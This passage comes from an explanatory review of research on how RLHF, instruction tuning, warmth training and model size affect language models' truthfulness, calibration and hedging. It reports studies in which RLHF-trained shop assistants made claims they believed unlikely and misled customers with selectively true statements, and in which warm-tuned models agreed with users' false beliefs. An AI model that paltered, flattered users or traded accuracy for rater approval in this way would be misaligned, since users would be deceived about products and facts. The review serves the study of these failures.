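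Here m₁ is the model's average belief in statements it claims are true, m₀ is its average belief in statements it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation between its beliefs and claims is r.

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to two statements and 10% to two others. If it asserts the first pair and denies the second, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts one of the unlikely statements, the index rises to 0.42. If it instead asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other, its claims have no relation to its beliefs and the index is 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because the index measures indifference, not lying.

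The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after RLHF. The model's beliefs remained fairly accurate, but it asserted features to which it gave a low probability far more often than before. RLHF therefore changed what the model reported much more than what it could work out. However, "indifference" may be too strong a word, because a model that says yes to nearly every customer will also score high, even if its beliefs still affect the few times it says no.

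The effect was much weaker outside the shop. The researchers used an AI judge to count paltering, which means misleading with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering increased by 57.8% in the shop but by 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant. These counts are less certain than the results based on the table of product features, because human annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance on which answers contained paltering and similar faults.

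Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, also became more harmful after RLHF. In the shop, it worsened the outcome of a customer's purchase by 0.49 on the researchers' scale before RLHF and by 0.89 after. Unsupported claims did about as much harm as before. A customer who asks for evidence may catch an unsupported claim, but won't catch a true statement that leaves out the main drawback that way.

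### A warmer tone

Training can make a model less accurate even when it involves no rater or reward. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses.

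All five models became less accurate. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, above the average on plain questions. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the claim, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

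As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, apart from Llama 3.1 8B on the knowledge test. They had mostly kept the relevant abilities but used them less reliably in conversation.

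The warm models wrote shorter answers than the original models (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877), so extra statements can't explain these errors as they can in FLAME. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth in human writing often accompanies a reluctance to contradict people, and that a model trained to be warm learns that reluctance too. The rewritten examples may have taught some of this directly, since a rewrite can soften a correction without stating anything false, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of them with the original versions.

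Warmth training can also make models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, reduced this problem in experiments on four models by rewriting the user's side of the training conversations to be less agreeable and pairing it with warm, calming replies. The work concerns safety, not factual accuracy, but it is evidence that the side effects of a warm style can depend on the training examples, so developers may be able to reduce them by choosing better examples.

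### Fewer inventions in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential RLHF experiment, found that models became more truthful. The researchers hired 40 contractors using a screening test and turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then used PPO to optimize the fine-tuned model against the reward model. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3.

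InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in accuracy as well as approval. It made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on closed-domain tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

Closed-domain tasks such as summarization are unusually easy to check because the source is in the prompt. A biography written from memory has no source in the prompt, so the same training could improve a model's summaries while making its biographies worse.

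The comparison also favoured RLHF because it started from GPT-3, a base model that may have added unrelated material to summaries simply by failing to follow the instruction. It covers the whole of post-training, so the demonstrations may account for much of the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues also relied mainly on their contractors' ratings. If training had made some made-up claims more convincing, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the contractors could have missed them.

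RLHF lowered performance on several public tests, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by continuing to train on pretraining text during RLHF.

### Whether raters can check, and whether truth is rewarded

Most of these results make sense if training favours whatever earns approval, and errors cost approval only when a rater catches them. Suppose that a detail earns an answer one point if the rater accepts it and costs three points if the rater finds that it is false. If the detail has a chance q of being right and the rater catches a share d of false details, its average value is:

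1 − 4d(1 − q)

If a rater catches every error, a detail is worth including only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, as on a test that gives one point for a right answer and deducts three for a wrong one. If the rater catches half of the errors, the threshold falls to 50%. If the rater catches one in ten, even a detail that is certainly false gains 0.6 points on average, so training encourages the model to include it. A larger penalty would help, but at that detection rate it would have to exceed nine points for false details to lose points on average.

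InstructGPT's closed-domain tasks are close to the case in which raters catch most errors. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' hurried readers caught about half of the wrong answers even before training, and the shop's customers could not catch a false claim about a product until after they had rated the conversation. The share of errors that raters catch can also fall during training, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment when the model's mistakes became more convincing, so a penalty that was large enough at the start could be too small by the end.

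Instruction tuning needs a separate explanation because the model imitates example responses and no one scores its answers. The outcome depends on what the model learns from the examples besides their style. Llama 2 learned from FLAME's human-written responses to give details it didn't reliably know, and models trained on Ibrahim and colleagues' warm responses apparently learned to contradict users less.

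Developers can also reward truth directly, as Wen and colleagues did with known solutions and Lin and colleagues did with a fact-checker. Rewarding only truth may make answers worse in other ways. When Lin and colleagues used only factual comparisons in preference training, unsupported statements fell from 26.8 to 23.9 per biography, but on general requests the AI judge preferred the resulting answers to the standard version's only 40.8% of the time. Adding ordinary preferences raised that rate to 51.7%, but unsupported statements rose to 30.3 per biography, still fewer than the 35.0 after standard training.

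## Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training can change a model's confidence even when it hardly changes what the model gets right. Researchers usually measure this by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities each model assigns to the options.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models from Anthropic with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The probabilities that the largest models assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few example questions with answers, but worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

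Models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated on the same kind of test, but a simple temperature adjustment corrected much of the error. A higher temperature makes probabilities less extreme without changing their order. At a temperature of 2, for example, two options with probabilities of 96% and 4% (odds of 24 to 1) become 83% and 17% (odds of about 5 to 1). Apparently, RLHF had inflated these models' confidence fairly evenly, and their probabilities still showed which options were less likely to be correct.

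OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known example of calibration getting worse after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. But RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the report a notable exception to developers' silence about calibration.

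OpenAI calculated the ECE of 0.074 over all four options, so it can understate the error in the model's chosen answers. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer 90% confidence and is right 75% of the time. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points in that answer and underconfident by a total of 15 points in the other three. The average error over the four options is 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 points, or 0.075, which is half the error for the chosen answer alone.

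### Six open models

When a base model becomes a chatbot, both its parameters and the format of its prompts change. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these changes by testing six base models on MMLU questions, then the post-trained versions with the same plain prompt, and finally the post-trained versions in their normal chat format. The table's accuracy figures for post-trained models come from the chat format.

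| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
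| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the calibration loss came from the training itself, since average ECE tripled before the chat format was applied. The average Brier score also worsened, from 0.15 to 0.23, although higher accuracy on its own tends to improve it.

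Within each family, the larger post-trained model had a lower ECE than the smaller one, mainly because it made fewer mistakes. A model that gave every chosen answer 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, so overconfidence can raise ECE less in a more accurate model. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B was wrong 42% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42, about as high as overconfidence could make it. Dividing ECE by the share of wrong answers gives 54% for the smaller Llama and 53% for the larger, 89% and 82% for the two Qwen models, and about 100% and 96% for the two Gemma models.

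This comparison assumes that the figures cover only the chosen answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but they report a Brier score of 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, and at that model's accuracy, scoring all four options could not produce a score above about 0.36. Their ECE figures are therefore probably not comparable with OpenAI's.

Some of the calibration lost in post-training can be recovered. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that using a base model's confidence as a reference cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.21 to 0.07.

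### Why rewards increase confidence

Pretraining penalises overconfidence, while a reward for right answers can encourage it. Suppose a model meets many questions with two plausible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. If the model gives the first answer a probability of c, its average loss in pretraining is:

−0.6 ln c − 0.4 ln(1 − c)

The loss is 0.696 when c is 70% and falls to its minimum of 0.673 when c is 60%, so pretraining pushes the model's confidence towards its accuracy. Under reinforcement learning with one point for a right answer, the average reward is:

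0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c

This is 0.52 when c is 60% and 0.60 when c is 100%, so the model scores highest by always giving the likelier answer, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used a similar argument about pretraining loss to predict which models would be calibrated on open-ended questions. Evaluators can't measure confidence on these questions by the probability of a single letter, as they can on multiple-choice questions, because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". The researchers therefore sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence.

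Across more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were calibrated as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Poor calibration after post-training is therefore not just an effect of the multiple-choice format.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which training step affected calibration. The base model and the version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. But the theory only predicts calibration on questions like those in the training data, so instruction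 tuning can still cause overconfidence on other questions.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They instruction-tuned three base models on data in widely used languages and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The table gives averages over all 42 languages for two of the training datasets.

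| Model | ECE, base | ECE after OpenHermes | ECE after Tulu3Mixture | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 | 3.3 to 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 1.8 to 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

In Yoruba, which the training data did not include, the model's confidence rose while its accuracy stayed the same. Speakers of languages with little training data may therefore get answers that are more confident but no more accurate.

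But the size of the effect varies greatly. The same OpenHermes data raised Gemma's ECE by 0.27 and Mistral's by 0.01. On MMLU-ProX, a second test with up to ten options per question, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.13. Huang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by changing the training targets so that the model never learned to put all its probability on one token.

Rewarding only verified answers does not prevent overconfidence either. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its confidence became nearly uniform and therefore less useful for deciding which answers to check.

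Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence with a version of ECE that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although training also made the model more accurate.

They also offer a proof that maximising accuracy leads a model to put all its probability on one response. This claim is too strong as stated, because when several responses are correct, spreading the probability among them earns the same reward. The risk is that a model that has learned to commit to one response may commit just as firmly to a wrong one when it meets a new question.

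Base models can also be underconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues found when they had them write out their reasoning on school mathematics problems. The most common final answer among 50 samples was almost always right, but too many of the samples gave a different one. In the researchers' theory, a model is calibrated only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing, which it usually can't do for a problem that takes several steps.

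### Answers in the model's own turn

Chat software marks each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the assistant. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their base models had no way to distinguish their own text from text from someone else. Chat models have this information, and it affects their confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each post-trained model a question and an answer, with the answer placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, an effect the researchers call ownership bias. The average increase was 16 percentage points when they measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage and 27 when the model chose a phrase such as "very high".

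Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted all four options one at a time, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. The totals were 198% to 315% when the options appeared in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's message. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

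Sycophancy would produce the opposite, since a model that deferred to users would be more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it had grounds for giving it. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, since the request for a percentage, for example, referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

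The size of the bias varied by model. When asked for percentages, Llama 3.1 70B was only 1.5 points more confident in its own answers, while Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, was 8, 11 and 22 points more confident with the three methods. The bias also appeared on a version of MMLU without listed options, so it doesn't depend on showing the model several candidate answers.

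The finding suggests that someone who wants a model to judge its own answer can get a better-calibrated opinion by pasting the question and answer into a new message and asking whether the answer is correct, without saying that the model wrote it. On MMLU, this lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26. Models are still overconfident, as the totals above 100% show, and the original answer sounds as sure as before.

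### Stated percentages and hidden probabilities

A user can ask a model how sure it is instead of relying on token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that chatbots' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their underlying probabilities. Most of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so they estimated these by asking each question ten times and taking the share of responses that gave the most common answer. They then asked the models to state a percentage for either a single guess or each of four guesses. With four guesses, they used the one with the highest percentage. The table gives the ECE for each method on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

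| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On these questions, most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses, which required the model to consider alternatives. Asking for a single percentage helped ChatGPT and GPT-4 only slightly and made calibration worse for both versions of Claude. It worked better on trivia, where it cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.078 to 0.024.

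Better calibration also did not always make it easier to tell which answers to doubt. Tian and colleagues measured the accuracy of a model's most confident answers. By this measure, Claude 1's single stated percentages were less useful than repeated sampling on all three tests, even where they were better calibrated.

Studies from 2026 found that models' stated confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy than their token probabilities. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests. After instruction tuning, the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, from an average of 0.05 to 0.13. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine, with the average going from 0.31 to 0.25. But stated confidence was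 never better calibrated than token probabilities, and it equalled them only once.

Tuning could lower a model's ECE while making it overconfident. On one science test, Llama got 82.2% of the questions right both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. Its ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.085 because it went from 33 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident. The tuned model's percentages were more accurate on average, but overconfidence is the more dangerous error. Qwen remained underconfident on all three tests.

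Proskurina and colleagues also had each model explain its answer to every question five times. After tuning, the five explanations shared more of their wording in all nine comparisons. On one test, this remained true for explanations of equal length on questions where both versions chose the same answer. A user who asks again to check an answer may therefore get much the same argument, which adds little independent evidence. The variety of word pairs within the explanations rose in some comparisons and fell in others, so the models did not simply develop a smaller vocabulary.

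Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report much larger errors for stated percentages, with an average ECE of 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for post-trained models in chat format. But they asked about every option, so a model that gave all four options 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.65. Their figures therefore mainly measure how readily a model endorses a wrong answer that someone else has written into the model's turn.

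These differences in method explain much of the conflict with Tian and colleagues, who used sampled answers instead of exact probabilities and scored only the answers the models preferred. The studies also tested different models. In Tian and colleagues' tests, stated confidence helped least consistently with Llama 2 and Claude 1, while most of the 2026 evidence comes from open models, many of them small. Their result may still hold for the best current models, particularly when the model gives several guesses, but a model's stated percentage is not always more reliable than its probabilities.

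### Hedging in ordinary answers

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the user sees the letter it chose but not the probability it gave that letter. If post-training raises the probability of option B from 70% to 95%, a user who asks once will probably see "B" either way. The change matters to software that uses the probabilities to decide which answers a person should review. It can also affect users who ask repeatedly, because the model will give a different answer 5% of the time instead of 30%. Neither effect shows whether the model uses words like "probably" when it should.

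*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews separate studies of wording, which found that models tend to favour decisive answers and use few hedges. In one study, models' stated confidence averaged 94% whatever the quality of their explanations. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when a plain statement of risk could matter most.

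Researchers test whether a model's wording fits its confidence by scoring how assertive each statement sounds and comparing this with how consistently the model repeats the claim. An AI judge can do the scoring, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between such a judge's scores and human ratings of short answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure of this kind, where 0.5 means that assertiveness is unrelated to confidence.

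A model could still be informative if it used hedges in its own consistent way. Its "perhaps" might always mean 90% confidence, and a regular user could learn that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain and to use at most one hedge per sentence. For each sentence, they sampled more responses to the same question and calculated:

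confidence = 1 − share of the other responses that contradict the sentence

They then averaged this figure over all sentences that contained a given phrase, such as "I think". They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate group.

Different phrases had similar average confidence. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of these averages was 16% of their mean, so if the mean were 80%, a typical phrase would be within about 13 points of it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would be within about six points. The meaning of a phrase also shifted between tasks, so a user who learned what "I think" meant in trivia answers could not safely apply it to medical ones. Using a phrase's average from one dataset to predict GPT-5's confidence in individual sentences gave an average error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on others.

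Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For such models, readers can learn more from whether a sentence has a hedge than from which hedge it uses.

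Liu and Cohan did not compare base models with their post-trained versions, so their results don't show whether post-training made hedges less informative. The models were also told to hedge, so the results provide little evidence of how often they hedge unprompted. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method for rewriting answers so that their wording fits the model's confidence, and calls the underlying problem "largely unsolved".

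Even wording that perfectly matched this kind of confidence could mislead, because a model can consistently repeat a false claim. If it gives the same wrong birthday in every sample, it counts as fully confident, and stating that date without hedging would faithfully express its confidence.

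## Comparisons across model size

Developers often release a model family in several sizes, measured by number of parameters. Comparing these versions helps show how much increasing size improves factual reliability, although developers may also change the data or training method between them.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found in *TruthfulQA* that the largest models of the time were generally the least truthful on 817 questions about common misconceptions, though their answers were more informative. The benchmark counted "no comment" as a truthful answer, so a small model could score well by saying little.

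Some later studies conclude that larger models are more accurate, and others conclude that they are less reliable. Most of these findings are compatible, because the researchers counted different failures and divided them by different totals.

### From unusable answers to wrong ones

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The smallest had 350 million parameters, and the largest BLOOM models had 176 billion.

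Zhou and colleagues tested the models on five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another city, answering science questions, and reworking information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They worded each question 15 ways and used software to classify about 4.2 million answers as correct, avoidant or incorrect.

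Larger and post-trained models gave more correct answers. They also avoided answering much less often, almost never in GPT-4's case, but wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. Among models whose training computation was known, wrong answers did not become less common as training computation increased, and among base models they became considerably more common.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the share of failures that were wrong answers and found that it rose strongly with scale. This measure is the same as AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, but without the category for partly correct answers. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* quotes José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, as saying that models "are answering almost everything these days".

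Much of the early avoidance came from base models producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which Zhou and colleagues counted as avoidant along with refusals and admissions of ignorance. Such text is less harmful than a wrong answer that a reader believes, but it doesn't show that the older models could identify questions beyond their ability. Post-trained models were more likely to avoid a question by saying that they didn't know, which is an improvement, but they did this too inconsistently to make up for the overall fall in avoidance. In most cases, neither kind of model avoided hard questions much more often than easy ones.

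The shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and avoided add up to 100%, so correct and wrong answers can both increase only if avoidance falls. When a model avoids almost no questions, as GPT-4 did, any further gain in correct answers on the same test has to come almost entirely from a drop in wrong ones.

Increasing size also did not make models reliable on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and every LLaMA model got less than 60% of the easiest questions right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 3,913 plus 92, which a model can get right in one wording and wrong in another. A user who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers would probably trust it with this sum.

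The study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning, and a calculator would remove the addition errors. A press release about the study, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, states that the problems persisted in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it gives no figures. Both models are now old.

### People checking the answers

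Zhou and colleagues also recruited people online to judge whether the models' outputs were correct, avoidant or incorrect, with "unsure" as a fourth option. According to Futurism, participants misjudged the accuracy of answers between 10% and 40% of the time.

Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check because anyone can see whether a word uses the right letters. On the other tasks, they were unreliable at catching errors at almost every level of difficulty. They could tell that a question was hard, but were no more likely to reject the answer.

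Most participants were not experts, so a chemist would presumably have done better on the chemistry questions. Zhou and colleagues report these mistakes by question difficulty, not model size, so their result shows that people are poor at catching errors, but not that larger models' errors are harder to catch.

### A scaling law for references

Smith and colleagues tested newer models on a task in which nearly every model gives an answer. As described earlier, they asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, and collected 8,913 references. Their main analysis covers 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

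These 16 models returned 97% of the requested references as separate, correctly formatted citations, but their average content scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.70 out of 1. The content score combines how well a citation's details match a real publication with how relevant that publication is to the topic. Even small models were near the maximum on form, so the gap between form and content narrowed as content scores rose with model size.

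Smith and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

z = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, and stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | Topic with 100 works | Topic with 10,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
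|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 40 billion | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 400 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Making a model ten times larger improves the predicted score as much as having about 1,650 times as many works on the topic. Smith and colleagues attribute this pattern to interference. A network stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the facts overlap. A larger network has less overlap, and a frequently repeated fact is represented more strongly. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. The explanation resembles Guo and Li's argument that models run short of capacity for arbitrary facts.

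Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. But even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. In either case, looking up the references is clearly the better option.

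Size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in scores, and differences in training could account for much of the other 40%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, well above Qwen3 8B (0.05) and even Gemma 3 27B (0.22). Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, lower than the 0.61 scored by Llama 3.1 70B, an older model of the same size. Reasoning before answering raised the score of Qwen3 8B but lowered the scores of the 14B and 32B versions, so the reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues left out would not necessarily do better at recall.

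The law covers only references in English, and the prompt discouraged models from abstaining. Matthew Smith, one of the five researchers, co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four compared its verdicts with human ones. In 301 ratings, the service accepted no fabricated references and failed to confirm 17 real ones.

### Errors later in an answer

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that larger models become less reliable as they write. He tested Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 models on long answers and had Claude check each claim against web pages or a fixed collection of documents. He then used a statistical model to estimate how often claims were unsupported at the start and end of an answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on biographies from the FActScore test. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

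| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 31.7 |

The 32B model's error rate more than triples over the course of a biography, while the 0.6B model's hardly changes. But the 0.6B model gets almost everything wrong from the first claim. Even at the end of a biography, the 32B model makes unsupported claims less than half as often as the 0.6B model does at the start.

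According to Chakrabarti's summary, this kind of decay grows by a factor of up to 39 with model size. That factor compares a 5.8% rise for the 1.7B model with a 229.6% rise for the 32B model. The smallest model is excluded because its rise was not statistically significant. In percentage points, the rise for the 32B model is about six times that for the 1.7B model.

A relative measure can hardly show any decay in a model whose error rate starts near 100%, because a rate of 97.0% cannot rise by more than 3.1% of itself. Odds, the ratio of unsupported to supported claims, don't have this ceiling. Between the start and the end of a biography, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.3 for the 1.7B model, 5.9 for the 4B model and 5.2 for the 32B model. If the 0.6B model's odds also rose by a factor of 5.2, its error rate would rise by only 2.5% of itself. Measured by odds, larger models decay more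 than the smallest ones, but the trend is not steady and the factor is far below 39.

Size helped less between the two largest models, and moving from 14B to 32B did not reliably reduce errors in long answers. The 32B model's claims were slightly better supported than the 14B model's at the start of an answer but less well supported by the end, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Over whole answers, the 14B model had a larger share of supported claims on biographies (67.2%, compared with 65.1%) and on subjects from real chatbot conversations (42.3%, compared with 37.1%). The 32B model did better on a third set of prompts (75.2%, compared with 68.7%).

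Chakrabarti attributes the decay to models building on their own mistakes. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3 0.6B made an unsupported claim 74% of the time after a supported one and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 29% and 50%. The rate rose more for the larger model after an unsupported claim, but it was still lower than the smaller model's rate after a supported one.

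The order of the facts may account for some of this. Biographies usually begin with the best-known facts about a person and move on to obscure details. A very small model has learned neither, while a larger one may have learned only the best-known facts. This difference, which Smith and colleagues' law would predict, would produce the same pattern even if earlier mistakes had no effect.

To test his explanation, Chakrabarti compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next words with those of a larger model from the same family. For each word he calculated:

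disagreement = ln(model's probability) − ln(larger model's probability)

The average squared disagreement is the square of the average disagreement plus the variance, which measures how unevenly the two models disagree across the possible words. The variance's share of the total rose from 31% for Qwen3 1.7B to 49% for Qwen3 14B, although both parts shrank. When Chakrabarti reduced the variance and held the average fixed, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% in six models.

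This is evidence that an early choice of words affects later errors, since the same model did better on the same prompts after the change. But the method consults a larger model at every step, and some of the improvement could come from that model's knowledge. The method also isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who can run the larger model could use its answers instead.

When a model makes several unsupported claims in a row, the later ones may be harder to detect automatically. Semantic entropy, a common warning sign, measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question again. It was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the first.

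All of this concerns models with their reasoning mode switched off. Nobody checked Claude's verdicts on the claims by hand.

### The right subject with the wrong details

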